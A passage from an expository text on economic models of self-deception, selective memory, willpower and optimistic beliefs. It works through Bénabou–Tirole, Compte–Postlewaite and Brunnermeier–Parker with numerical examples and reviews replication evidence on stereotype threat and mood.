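Forgetting bad news makes good news harder to believe. A scientist who never remembers criticism can't tell whether she did well, even when she did. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a ruler whose courtiers are afraid to bring him bad news.

At β = 0.75, she loses more from this doubt than she gains from denial. After a bad report, denial raises her payoff from 0.075 to about 0.080. After a good result, an honest scientist puts her chance of success at 0.8, takes on projects costing up to 0.6 and gets 0.300. A scientist in denial takes on only projects costing up to 0.42 and gets 0.248. Bad reports arrive 60% of the time, so her average payoff is 0.147 in denial and 0.165 with honesty.

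Denial doesn't make the scientist take on more projects overall in this example. An honest scientist takes on 60% of projects after a good result and 30% after a bad report, which is 42% overall. A scientist in denial takes on 42% in both cases. She takes on more projects when her chance of success is 0.4 and fewer when it is 0.8, so 24% of the projects on offer succeed instead of 26%. With other cost distributions, denial can also change the total number of projects she takes on.

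Denial can therefore persist even though it makes a person worse off. At β = 0.75, she might escape by switching to the honest equilibrium, but at β = 0.6 no honest equilibrium exists, because whenever a bad report arrives she is better off forgetting it. Denial then gives her 0.132, while honesty would give her 0.148 if she were unable to forget.

This gives people a reason to make forgetting harder before they know what the news will be. Darwin's rule did this, and so does confiding in a friend who will bring up the embarrassing episode later. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that therapists can play a similar role, and can also show a person that she can live with herself more honestly.

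Denial leaves Self 1 just as uninformed as strategic ignorance would, since she learns nothing from the referee in either case, but the scientist chooses denial after seeing the report. When she chooses not to send the pilot study out, she weighs the good news she might miss against the bad news she might avoid. Once she has a bad report in hand, she considers only that report and no longer takes into account the cases where the news is good, which are the cases where denial harms her.

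### When denial pays

Whether denial pays depends on how often the work is very costly. Let φ(c) be the probability density of the effort cost c. Bénabou and Tirole prove that, when forgetting is free, forgetting all bad news is better on average than remembering all of it if

−d ln φ(c)/d ln c > (2 − β)/(1 − β)

at every cost. The left side is roughly the percentage by which the density falls when the cost rises by 1%. If the inequality is reversed at every cost, honesty is better. Uniform costs have a constant density, so the left side is zero and honesty is better at every β below 1.

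The condition is strict. With β = 0.75, its right side is 5, so a cost twice as high must be less than 1/32 as likely. The factor is 1/8 with β = 0.5 and 1/2048 with β = 0.9. Denial is therefore more likely to benefit people with weak willpower, but even for them, very costly tasks must be rare.

An example with two possible costs shows why. Suppose a project costs 0.35 nine times out of ten and 0.58 otherwise, with β = 0.75 and the same abilities as before. After a bad report, an honest scientist never works, because her threshold is 0.3, while a scientist in denial works when the cost is 0.35 and gains 0.05. After a good report, a scientist works at 0.35 with either habit, but at 0.58 she works only if she is honest, and this is the only case where denial harms her. On average, denial gives 0.189 and honesty gives 0.171. If the higher cost came up half the time, denial would give 0.105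 and honesty 0.134.

Bénabou and Tirole conclude that positive thinking can benefit a person whose tasks are very difficult and whose willpower is fairly weak. "Very difficult" is slightly misleading, because denial works best when most tasks are just hard enough to deter someone who knows her weaknesses, and few are hard enough to deter someone who is unsure of her strengths.

### People who only partly see through themselves

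The scientist so far makes full allowance for her own forgetfulness. Real people probably don't, but Bénabou and Tirole think it even less plausible that they make no allowance at all. To cover the cases in between, they replace the formula for r with

r = q/(q + π(1 − q)(1 − λ))

where π measures how far she sees through herself. When π = 1 she allows for all her forgetting, and when π = 0 she takes every clear memory at face value. The average error can now be above zero, because she underestimates how much bad news she has lost.

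With β = 0.6 and uniform costs, the scientist practises denial at every value of π.

| π | Estimate in denial | Average error | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | +0.07 | 0.140 |
| 0 | 0.80 | +0.24 | 0.154 |

Honesty would give her 0.148, so denial is better for her only if she is quite naive, with π below about 0.19. A completely naive person still fully believes good news, so she loses nothing after receiving it, and she forgets bad news only when forgetting helps her. That is why Bénabou and Tirole say that self-delusion without any self-awareness would be beneficial whenever people practised it.

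In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole maintain that their main results don't require naivety, and that naivety only strengthens them. That is true of the result that most people can overrate themselves. But the model can explain why people would be overconfident on average only by assuming some naivety. Whether denial is good for the scientist in this example also depends on that assumption, so it matters a good deal how naive people really are.

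### When people judge their willpower by their lapses

In the memory game, the scientist is unsure of her ability but knows how weak her willpower is. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, study a person who is unsure of her willpower. She feels how strong it is while resisting a temptation, but afterwards she can't recall how strong the craving was, so she judges her willpower by what she remembers doing.

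Suppose a woman wants to drink less over a weekend. Each morning she can start drinking, which is worth 1 to her, or try to abstain. If she tries, she faces a craving in the afternoon. Holding out is worth −2 to her that afternoon but brings later benefits worth 5. Giving in is worth 1.5, because half a day without alcohol is better than none. By her long-run standard, holding out is best.

In the afternoon, the cost of holding out feels like 2/β, which is 2.5 if her willpower is strong (β = 0.8) and 3.85 if it is weak (β = 0.52). Holding out adds 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 to her later benefits, so on Sunday, when she has no further days to think about, she holds out if her willpower is strong and gives in if it is weak.

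On Sunday morning, drinking at once is tempting too, and its value of 1 feels like 2. If she thinks there is a probability ρ that her willpower is strong, she tries to abstain only if

3ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ) ≥ 2

so ρ must be at least 1/3. Otherwise she sees no point in trying.

This gives her a reason to behave well on Saturday. Suppose she starts the weekend with ρ = 0.5 and her willpower is actually weak. If she gives in on Saturday and remembers it, she will know that she is weak, and on Sunday she will start drinking in the morning and get 1 instead of 1.5. Holding out on Saturday is therefore worth 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, which is more than the 3.85 she seems to give up by doing so. She keeps her resolution even though nobody enforces it, preserves her good opinion of herself, and tries again on Sunday.

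On Sunday she is more confident than the facts warrant. This helps her even though she gives in that afternoon, but only because a partial effort is worth more to her than none. If she were starting a business that would be worthless unless she saw it through, she would be better off knowing that she was likely to quit.

Bénabou and Tirole show that among people with equal willpower, those who start with more confidence in it control themselves better. Suppose the woman starts with confidence ρ = 0.25. If weak-willed people always held out on Saturday, holding out would be no evidence of strength, and ρ would stay too low for her to try on Sunday. In equilibrium, a weak-willed woman holds out two-thirds of the time, so holding out is just enough evidence of strength to raise ρ to 1/3. If someone else had kept her from drinking on Saturday, she would have learned nothing about her willpower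 and would have given up on Sunday morning. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain how strict outside control can leave people less able to control themselves later.

An experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001) gives the theory some support. For each participant, they found a pair of payments where the person preferred the smaller one today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one if both were delayed by another ten days. They then told participants that they would face the same choice five times and could choose differently each time. A third switched to the larger, later payment. Among those who were also told that their present choice was the best guide to their future ones, 46% switched, but the sample was too small to show that this suggestion made a difference. The results suggest that people treat a choice as a precedent, but they don't show that participants worried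 about what the choice revealed about their willpower. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had tested this directly.

Here, remembering failure is useful. If the woman expected to remember a lapse only half the time, holding out on Saturday would be worth 3.75 and she would give in. This is why diaries and separate envelopes for household money can help, although they don't prevent anyone from drinking or overspending. A diary is useful only if its owner keeps it honestly, and after a lapse she would prefer not to. Bénabou and Tirole show that it can work anyway if inventing a convincing false entry takes enough effort. She then writes down her successes and leaves the page blank after a lapse, and when she later sees the blank page, she concludes that she lapsed.

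People can also care too much about keeping a good opinion of themselves. Illness or a family celebration may be a good reason to break a personal rule, but later a person may be unable to tell whether it was a good reason or an excuse. Bénabou and Tirole find that weak-willed people then give in more often, because they can blame the circumstances. Strong-willed people may hold out even when it isn't worth it, because they don't want to look weak to themselves. Holding out in this way can lead to the compulsive behaviour of a miser, a workaholic or a person with anorexia, and this is more likely in people who have little confidence in their willpower. Such a person may be better off if she can forget her lapses altogether.

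## When confidence itself raises the chance of success

In Bénabou and Tirole's models, confidence changes what a person decides to do but not how well she does it. Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer has no trouble with willpower and chooses cases by comparing her forecast with the cost, but in court, doubt makes her voice shake and her arguments less convincing. Fear can also hurt the performance of a golfer with a putt to win a tournament or an academic giving a job talk, and neither can stop trembling just by deciding to.

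### A record that leaves out some losses

Compte and Postlewaite write her chance of winning as

ρ(φ) = κ(φ)ρ0

Here φ is the share of past cases that she remembers winning, and ρ0 is her chance of winning when she is fully confident. Her confidence, κ, rises with φ and reaches 1 if she remembers only wins. Her chance of winning is therefore at most ρ0, and doubt can lower it.

Suppose ρ0 = 0.6 and κ = 0.8 + 0.2φ, so that her chance of winning is 0.48 + 0.12φ. Compte and Postlewaite suggest imagining that one past case comes to mind at random before each trial. If she won that case, she argues at her best and has a 0.6 chance of winning. If she lost it, she is rattled and her chance falls by a fifth, to 0.48.

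Her record includes every win but not every loss. After a loss, there is a probability γ that she blames untypical circumstances, such as a prejudiced jury, and leaves the case out. Compte and Postlewaite base this on research suggesting that people credit their successes to lasting qualities and blame their failures on passing circumstances. An economist, for example, credits an accepted paper to his own ability but blames a rejection on the referee missing the point.

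A record can also become flattering in other ways. The lawyer may win a quiet case and tell herself she would also have won it in front of reporters. A lecturer who gets thin applause can decide the talk succeeded because one person praised it afterwards.

The lawyer doesn't choose γ, and in the basic model she doesn't know about it. She takes her record at face value, like the completely naive scientist in the memory game, so lawyers like her can be overconfident on average.

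### Where memory and performance agree

Suppose first that she remembers every loss, and that a lucky start leaves her with a record of 80% wins. Her chance of winning is then 0.48 + 0.12 × 0.8, or 0.576. She wins fewer than 80% of her next cases, so her record gets worse and her confidence falls with it. The decline stops where the record matches the results it produces:

φ = 0.48 + 0.12φ

This gives φ = 0.545. If she starts with an unlucky record instead, it climbs to the same point.

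Now suppose she dismisses some losses. Out of 100 cases she wins 100ρ and records them all. She loses 100(1 − ρ) and records only a fraction 1 − γ of them. The win rate she remembers is therefore

φ = ρ/(ρ + (1 − γ)(1 − ρ))

which is higher than ρ whenever γ is above 0. In the long run, φ must satisfy this equation and ρ must equal 0.48 + 0.12φ. With γ = 0.27, she wins about 55.6 cases in 100 and records 32.4 of the 44.4 that she loses. She remembers winning 63.2%, and a remembered rate of 63.2% is exactly what makes her win 55.6%.

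Compte and Postlewaite mostly assume that the slope of ρ(φ) is below 1, which rules out more than one such point when the record is accurate. In an appendix they allow a steeper slope, and then early luck can have permanent consequences. In an extreme case, a lawyer wins 70% of her cases if she remembers winning at least half, and 35% otherwise. If she starts badly and remembers everything, she stays at 35%.

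Dismissing half her losses would get her out of this slump. Out of every 100 cases, she would remember 35 wins and about 32 losses. Her remembered win rate would be just over half, so her confidence would return and she would start winning 70% of her cases. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, her average payoff per case offered would rise from 0.061 to 0.237. She would then no longer need the bias to stay confident, and going back to an accurate record would raise her payoff slightly, to 0.245.

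### What the bias gains and loses

Compte and Postlewaite let the lawyer turn her record into a forecast in any way, as long as the forecast approaches her remembered win rate as the record grows. In the long run, then, she accepts every case that costs up to φ, and a bias in her record affects both her performance and her choice of cases.

Write φ* for the rate at which an accurate record settles, and φ∞ and ρ∞ for the remembered and true rates that result from a bias. If g(c) is the probability density of the cost c, the bias changes her payoff by the sum of three terms:

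- Better performance: ∫ (ρ∞ − φ*) g(c) dc, for c from 0 to φ*. She would have taken these cases anyway, and she now wins more of them.
- Good cases added: ∫ (ρ∞ − c) g(c) dc, for c from φ* to ρ∞. These cases are worth taking only because she has become a better advocate.
- Bad cases added: ∫ (ρ∞ − c) g(c) dc, for c from ρ∞ to φ∞. These cost more than they are worth, so this term is negative.

The table gives the three terms for the running example, with every cost between 0 and 1 equally likely.

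| γ | Remembered win rate | True win rate | Better performance | Good cases added | Bad cases added | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1488 |
| 0.10 | 0.575 | 0.549 | +0.0019 | +0.0000 | −0.0003 | 0.1504 |
| 0.27 | 0.632 | 0.556 | +0.0056 | +0.0001 | −0.0029 | 0.1516 |
| 0.50 | 0.724 | 0.567 | +0.0117 | +0.0002 | −0.0123 | 0.1484 |
| Almost 1 | 1.000 | 0.600 | +0.0298 | +0.0015 | −0.0800 | 0.1000 |

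The best bias is a γ of about 0.27, which raises her payoff by about 2%. If she dismisses more than roughly half her losses, she remembers winning more than about 71.8% of her cases and would be better off with an accurate record. If she dismisses nearly all her losses, she performs at her best but accepts almost every case, and her payoff falls by a third.

Compte and Postlewaite prove that some positive γ beats γ = 0 whenever confidence has any effect on performance. The reason is the one given earlier for small errors in general. Suppose she dismisses only one loss in a hundred. She becomes slightly better at every case she takes, which adds about 0.000185 to her payoff. She also takes a few bad cases, but they make up only a quarter of 1% of those on offer and none loses her more than 0.0025, so they subtract about 0.000003. The gain is about sixty times the loss. In symbols, the effect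 of a tiny bias is

dV/dγ = (dφ∞/dγ) × ρ′(φ*) × Pr(c ≤ φ*), at γ = 0

where V is her long-run payoff. The three factors are how much the bias improves her record, how much a better record improves her performance, and the share of cases she takes. All are positive, and the loss from bad cases doesn't appear because it is second-order.

The proof says nothing about how large the benefit is. In examples like this one, with evenly spread costs and a straight-line effect of confidence, the best bias raises the payoff by a fraction

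s²/(1 − 2s)

where s is the slope of ρ(φ), here 0.12. If a remembered loss lowered her chance by half instead of a fifth, s would be 0.3 and the best bias would be worth 22%. If it lowered her chance by a tenth, the bias would be worth only 0.4%. So the case for overconfidence depends heavily on how strongly confidence affects performance, and Compte and Postlewaite assume this effect without explaining it. They don't model what the lawyer does differently in court when she is nervous. They say only that she lacks full conscious control over everything that the task requires.

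### How long the long run takes

The result also applies only to the long run. Early in her career, the lawyer's forecasts may be badly wrong, and then an extra error isn't negligible. Dismissing losses brings her to a sensible forecast sooner if she starts out too pessimistic, but keeps her wrong for longer if she starts out too optimistic. Compte and Postlewaite concede that the overall effect on someone who cares a lot about the near future could be positive or negative.

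This matters for anyone who attempts few big projects. After ten cases, even an accurate record typically differs from its long-run value by about 0.18 because of luck, more than twice the gap between the remembered and true rates under the best bias. After a hundred cases, the typical error is about 0.06. A trial lawyer may handle that many cases, but most people will start far fewer businesses.

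The model predicts that as people accumulate a record, their forecasts will become less erratic but remain too high on average. Meer and Van Wesep (2007) tested this in *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* by comparing American college debaters' predictions of success with their results. Experienced debaters predicted more accurately than inexperienced ones but were still overconfident.

This seems to be weaker evidence than Meer and Van Wesep suggest for the view that overconfidence persists because it makes people better off. Any steady bias would produce the same pattern, even one that didn't benefit the debaters, and the comparison doesn't show whether confidence helped anyone win a debate. The finding does count against the idea that debaters fully correct for their selective memories. As Compte and Postlewaite point out, people who correctly allow for their own forgetting should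 form accurate estimates once they have enough experience.

### Feeling confident without forecasting success

The lawyer's record steadies her nerves in court, and she also uses it to decide which cases to accept. A flattering record helps only with her nerves. In the basic model, an inflated forecast is a side effect of feeling confident, and its only effect is to make her accept bad cases. Compte and Postlewaite themselves say that the bias in her memory is useful but the resulting overconfidence in her forecast is not.

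She would do better if she could keep her confidence in court separate from her forecast when choosing cases. If she still dismissed 27% of her losses but chose cases using her true chance of 0.556, she would stop taking the bad cases and her payoff would rise from 0.1516 to 0.1545. She would also have no reason to stop at 27%. If she felt in court that she had never lost, but chose cases using her true chance, which would then be 0.6, her payoff would be 0.18. That is 21% more than she gets with an accurate record. When the bias also inflates her forecast, the most she can gain from it is 2%.

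People sometimes arrange something close to this. A law firm can have one partner choose the cases, using its full record of wins and losses, and send a different partner to court. The second partner can then be as confident as she likes without costing the firm money on bad cases.

Compte and Postlewaite reply that the separation is unlikely to be complete within one person. To correct her forecast, the lawyer has to ask why her record looks so good, and this may remind her of losses she had put out of her mind. They model a lawyer who multiplies her forecast by a factor μ, no higher than 1, to allow for the bias, and they assume that a larger correction lowers her confidence. If she corrects slightly less than an accurate forecast requires, her confidence rises and she wins more often. This gain is first-order, while the harm to her choice of cases is second-order. She therefore does best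 if she underestimates how biased her record is, so she can know about the bias and still be overconfident.

The reply is sound if its assumption is true, but the better a person can separate the two beliefs, the less overconfidence it supports. Compte and Postlewaite also suggest a version in which confidence depends on both the remembered record and the forecast, which illustrates the point. Suppose that confidence in the running example depends on a weighted average of the two, and that she remembers almost no losses.

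| Weight on the forecast | Best forecast | True chance at that forecast | Payoff | Payoff with an accurate forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.1800 | 0.1800 |
| 0.5 | 0.614 | 0.577 | 0.1657 | 0.1650 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.556 | 0.1516 | 0.1488 |

When her confidence depends only on the forecast, she should overrate her chance by 0.076, as in the basic model. When it depends equally on both, she should overrate her chance by 0.037, and doing so is worth less than half of 1%. When it doesn't depend on the forecast at all, she should make the forecast accurate. In a footnote, Compte and Postlewaite accept that being able to hold both beliefs at once is "clearly welfare enhancing". Their argument for overconfident forecasts therefore applies to people who can't do this, or can't do it well.

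Whether people can fool themselves is a separate question. A man who sets his watch ahead to avoid being late soon learns to subtract the extra minutes. Compte and Postlewaite think the lawyer is different because she never decided to bias her view of her record and nothing regularly confronts her with the error. They expect self-flattery to be easiest when results are ambiguous, or when people work in teams and can blame a failure on someone else. They suggest that designing work this way may have some value, though less reliable feedback also has drawbacks.

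### How the psychology has fared

Compte and Postlewaite support their assumption with two groups of experiments. One concerns stereotype threat, the fear of confirming a negative stereotype about one's own group. In 1995 the psychologists Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave Black and white students difficult verbal problems from a graduate admissions test. Black students did worse when told that the problems measured their ability than when told that the study was about how people solve problems. In a later experiment, white men who were good at mathematics scored lower after hearing that Asian students outperform white students.

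The other group of experiments concerns mood. Researchers made people sad or happy, for example by having them read gloomy sentences about themselves, and then gave them a task. People in a depressed mood were worse at spotting contradictions in a text and slower at counting aloud to 50. In a Dutch experiment, people who had watched the Netherlands win the 1988 European football championship, followed by scenes with a puppy, reacted faster than people who had watched a film of an execution.

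Stereotype threat has replicated poorly in large studies, at least for women and mathematics. Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, describe eight direct replications, with 1,502 participants in total, of a 2005 experiment. In the original, which had 45 participants in the relevant comparison, the threat lowered women's scores by 0.82 standard deviations. In the replications it lowered them by 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 0.14. These results are very hard to reconcile with an effect near the original size.

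The evidence on race, which is closer to what Compte and Postlewaite cite, is thinner but also discouraging. Alston, Darity and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of stereotypes on black college test scores*, repeated the earlier designs at a historically Black university. Reminding students of the stereotype had no effect on their scores, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a white man. Duke Today (2022) notes that the results come from a single university, and stereotypes may affect students less where most of their classmates are Black. But Replication Index's *Hidden Figures* (2017) describes field experiments in which Stricker and Ward asked students about their ethnicity and gender when they took real standardized tests. Stricker and Ward did not find the drop in scores that Steele and Aronson had found after asking Black students about their race.

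Earlier studies of stereotype threat were less consistent than the theory's reputation suggested. *Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans* cites a previous meta-analysis in which only 78 of 181 effects were statistically significant. That alone is weak evidence against the theory, since small studies often miss real effects.

Murphy defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that the threat harms performance only when the stereotype is on a person's mind, the stakes are high and the test is very hard, and that many replications didn't meet these conditions. She also thinks that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened since the 1990s, while the effects for Black students persist. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the replication report,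 replies in effect that the theory must specify such conditions in advance.

Murphy's other main argument is that stereotype threat is a real and widespread experience whether or not scores fall. This doesn't support the economic model, because the lawyer gains from confidence only if being nervous makes her lose cases, not if it just makes her uncomfortable.

A much larger test may settle the question for race. Forscher, Taylor and colleagues planned a study across many laboratories in *Stereotype Threat in Black College Students Across Many Operationalizations* (2020). According to the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005*, it is expected to include 2,700 Black students at 27 sites and to use three procedures meant to increase stereotype threat and three meant to reduce it. Murphy describes the largest such test as still in progress.

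The mood experiments have a mixed record. *The influence of sad mood on cognition* (2007) called the direct evidence surprisingly limited and found robust results only for memory of emotional material. Some later experiments found that a sad mood makes people produce fewer words in a fluency task. But in *Neutral and negative mood induction in executive tasks of working memory*, the procedure worsened people's mood but had no effect on their working memory. A reasonable starting guess is that the result of a single experiment nobody has repeated has even odds of holding up. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reports on a major replication project with roughly that success rate.

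Even if all these findings were solid, few would apply directly to the lawyer, whose performance depends on how often she remembers succeeding at the same kind of task. Neither a stereotype about a group nor a film about puppies is a memory of that kind. Compte and Postlewaite acknowledge that only about half of the work they cite supports their specific assumption, and say they include the rest to show that psychological states can affect performance at all. Experiments that shift people's confidence in their own ability are a closer test.

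The model requires only that confidence have some effect on performance, however small, so the replications don't refute it. But they make a large benefit less plausible. If a remembered loss lowered the lawyer's chance of winning by 2% instead of 20%, some overconfidence would still be best for her, but it would raise her payoff by only about 0.015%.

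## When hopeful beliefs are enjoyable in themselves

Suppose confidence has no effect on how well the lawyer argues, and her willpower is perfect. An inflated belief then can't improve her results, but it may still make her happier. A year can pass between taking a case and hearing the verdict, and that year is more pleasant if she expects to win. Economists use the term "anticipatory utility" for the pleasure or distress people feel now because of what they expect later. In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, this utility is the only reason for overconfidence.

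### Balancing hope against results

The people in this theory always do what looks best given their beliefs. They hold what Brunnermeier and Parker call optimal expectations, which are the beliefs that maximize their well-being. Well-being here means the average, over a whole life, of how good a person feels at each date, which depends partly on what she expects.

If there is one period for looking forward and one for results, well-being is

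W = ½ × (the payoff she expects) + ½ × (the payoff she gets on average)

A person has to act on the same belief she enjoys. She can't look forward to being rich next year and also save as if she will be poor.

The lawyer from the standard case for accuracy has a true chance of 0.5 and faces evenly spread costs. If she believes her chance is p, she still gains 0.5p − p²/2 per case offered, but she expects to gain p²/2.

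| Belief | Payoff she expects | Payoff she gets | Well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (accurate) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.105 | 0.175 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |

The first 0.1 of exaggeration adds 0.055 to what she expects to earn and takes only 0.005 from what she actually earns. As before, the gain from a small error is first-order and the loss is second-order. In this example, each further exaggeration also adds more than it takes away, so her best belief is that she can't lose, even though it leads her to take every case and earn nothing on average.

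That result depends on how much anticipation counts. Brunnermeier and Parker mention an earlier version of the theory that allowed unequal weights. If anticipation made up a fifth of the lawyer's well-being instead of half, her best belief would be about 0.67, and it would raise her well-being by about 7%.

Brunnermeier and Parker stress that bias doesn't help people in their model by changing how they act. A person with accurate beliefs already chooses the actions that are best for her well-being, so any change that optimism makes to her choices worsens her results. They allow an exception when the pleasure of past consumption fades from memory, because a person then ranks dates differently as she ages, and a bias that changes her behaviour can help. The present-biased scientist needed confidence to make herself work, and the nervous lawyer needed it to argue well, but the lawyer in this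 section would get better results without it. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory is therefore a rival to the motivational explanations of overconfidence, since it implies that optimistic people enjoy the wait but get worse results.

### Why accuracy is almost never best

Brunnermeier and Parker work out the theory for an investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset with return R and a risky one with return R + Z. If she puts a share α into the risky asset, she will consume c = R + αZ. Write π(s) for the true probability of state s, π̂(s) for her belief and u for her utility from consumption. Her well-being is

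W = ½ Σ π̂(s) u(c(s)) + ½ Σ π(s) u(c(s))

and she chooses the α that makes the first sum as large as possible. Now move a little probability in her mind from a low-payoff state l to a high-payoff state h. At the best beliefs, the gain and the loss from doing so are equal:

½ [u(c(h)) − u(c(l))] = −½ [Σ π(s) u′(c(s)) Z(s)] × dα/dπ̂

The left side is the extra pleasure of anticipation. The right side is the harm to her actual results from the change in her portfolio. That change has no effect on anticipation, because she had already chosen the best α given her beliefs.

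If her beliefs are accurate, the sum in brackets on the right is zero, because that is the condition for the best portfolio. The left side is positive as long as she owns some of the risky asset, so a little optimism is better than none. Unlike the lawyer, the investor stops short of certainty, because Brunnermeier and Parker assume that she dreads having nothing to consume and so never stakes everything.

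### A market in which nobody is right

In one of their examples, identical investors trade a single risky asset. It pays 1.2 in a good state, which has a probability of 0.75, and 0.4 in a bad one, so it pays 1 on average. For every investor who owns some, another has sold it short, promising to pay whatever it turns out to be worth. Investors with accurate beliefs would price it at 1 and not trade.

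At a price of 1, investors with optimal expectations would all want to be pessimistic about the asset and sell it short, so nobody would buy. The price therefore has to fall until optimism is as attractive as pessimism. This happens at 0.986, where the investors split into optimists who buy the asset and pessimists who sell it short.

| | Buyers | Short sellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of investors | 78% | 22% |
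| Belief that the good state will occur (truth: 0.75) | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Position, as a share of wealth | 19% bought | 67% sold short |
| Result in the good state | +4% | −15% |
| Result in the bad state | −11% | +40% |
| Anticipation feels like a sure change in wealth of | +0.7% | +9% |
| The gamble is really as good as a sure change of | −0.5% | −7% |

Nobody holds the accurate belief, although everyone starts with the same information and the same tastes. The short sellers are pessimistic about the asset but optimistic about their bet against it. The example also shows that such beliefs may add little to well-being. When anticipation and results are averaged, each group is better off than an investor with accurate beliefs by the equivalent of less than 0.1% of wealth. This includes the short sellers, whose gamble is about as bad for them as losing 7% of their wealth.

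### The appeal of long shots

The short seller's bet is like a lottery ticket, since she will probably lose a modest amount but has some chance of a large gain. Brunnermeier and Parker prove that people with optimal expectations will buy an asset that is lopsided enough in this way, even though it loses money on average. The proof assumes that there is no limit to how much utility a large enough prize can bring. The buyer of a lottery ticket can greatly overestimate her tiny chance of winning, while someone who bets against the ticket has little room for extra hope because she already knows that it will almost certainly lose. German savings banks offer a plan on this principle, in which a fifth of each month's savings pays for a place in a lottery with a 10,000 euro prize.

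Brunnermeier, Gollier and Parker (2007), in *Optimal Beliefs, Asset Prices, and the Preference for Skewed Returns*, show why people focus on a single long shot. An investor bets more on an outcome she thinks is likely, and having money on it gives her a stronger motive to believe it will happen. When she can bet on every possible outcome separately, she overestimates the probability of exactly one and underestimates the rest. She chooses one that is unlikely or cheap to bet on, because betting on it reduces her consumption in the other outcomes the least. They use this to explain why many households hold a diversified fund plus a large stake in one or two companies, and why stocks with a small chance of a huge gain tend to earn lower average returns.

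However, the model can predict very large errors. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes and all bets have fair odds. With the utility function that Brunnermeier and colleagues use, the investor's best belief is that her favourite outcome has a 73% chance, and she stakes 73% of her wealth on it. Nine times out of ten, she ends up with 30% of what she started with. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that real households seem to lose only a modest amount from their lack of diversification. The model gets the direction of the mistake right but exaggerates its size, unless anticipation counts for much less than half of well-being or something else limits how optimistic beliefs become.

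Optimism shrinks in the model when mistakes would be very harmful. Brunnermeier and Parker's typical saver overestimates her future income, spends too much when young and is disappointed, on average, every year. If her income isn't very risky, she also turns down fair insurance against losing it. If it is very risky, her best beliefs are realistic enough that she buys the insurance. She may start out less happy than someone who was never offered any, because she has had to think about what could go wrong.

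### Where the idea came from

Jeremy Bentham and other early economists wrote about the pleasures of expectation, and William Stanley Jevons argued that people care about the future only because thinking about it affects how they feel now. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, trace the modern work on choosing one's beliefs to Akerlof and Dickens (1982). In Akerlof and Dickens's example, a worker in a dangerous industry plays down the risk of an accident because fear is unpleasant, and he may then go without safety equipment. He chooses the belief that best balances his peace of mind against this danger. Brunnermeier and Parker later applied the same trade-off to a person's whole life.

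In 2001 Caplin and Leahy proposed a more general way to put feelings about the future into economics. If p is a person's belief and a is her action, she maximizes

u(p) + δ Σ v(a, s) p(s)

The first term represents how the belief itself feels, which can be dread, suspense or hope depending on the term's shape. The second is the usual expected payoff. In this theory, people can't choose their beliefs directly. They respond correctly to evidence but can influence which evidence they see.

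*Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice* (Kőszegi 2006) applies the same approach to a person's opinion of herself. Ego utility, the pleasure of thinking oneself able, can produce overconfidence even in someone who reasons correctly. Suppose half of a group of students have a talent for research, and a test identifies talent correctly two times out of three. A student who passes puts her chance of being talented at 2/3 and takes no more tests, to protect her good opinion of herself. A student who fails takes a second test. Half of all the students end up believing that they are probably talented, whereas only 28% would if everyone took two tests. The average belief is still correct, as it was among the scientists with selective memories.

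### Who chooses the beliefs?

Caplin and Leahy object that Brunnermeier and Parker's model divides a person into two parts. One knows the true probabilities and uses them to pick the best illusion, and the other believes the illusion and acts on it. Since the first part chooses only once, before life begins, the model is hard to apply to people who form new beliefs throughout their lives. Leahy, in a talk also called *Wishful Thinking*, suggests reading it as a model of parents who shape their children's outlook.

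Brunnermeier and Parker accept that reading as one possibility, but they also allow that the beliefs are only "as if" someone had chosen them. They speculate that the brain may do this by starting out hopeful about everything, then using slower, conscious thought to correct the hopes that would lead to bad decisions. For example, a researcher assumes a paper will be easy to write until someone asks her to commit to presenting it next week.

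The last answer seems the best. Parents may well teach a child to be generally hopeful, but they can't know the true odds of the particular investments she will face at forty. The brain explanation requires only a rough sense of which mistakes matter. However, it gives no reason to expect exactly optimal beliefs, which the formulas assume.

The timing of the choice also matters. Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, imagines a couple deciding whether to hire a tent for a wedding reception. If they form their belief about the weather before they decide, too much optimism could leave the guests in the rain, so the theory predicts little or no bias. If they form it afterwards, optimism can no longer lead to a bad decision, so they may as well be certain of sunshine.

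### What choices can reveal

Economists normally infer what people want from what they choose. Spiegler (2008), in *On two points of view regarding revealed preference and behavioral economics*, examines the challenge to this principle from theories in which people get utility from their beliefs. In the principle's narrow form, saying that someone maximizes utility only describes her choices. Well-being in Brunnermeier and Parker's sense ranks beliefs, which people don't choose from a set of options, so it isn't utility of this kind.

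In the market example, an observer who sees only that a buyer has put 19% of her wealth into the asset can't tell that she is too optimistic. An investor with accurate beliefs would do the same if she minded risk much less (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 0.57 instead of 3). The observer can learn more from the short sellers. The asset earns more on average than the safe one, so no risk-averse investor with accurate beliefs would bet against it.

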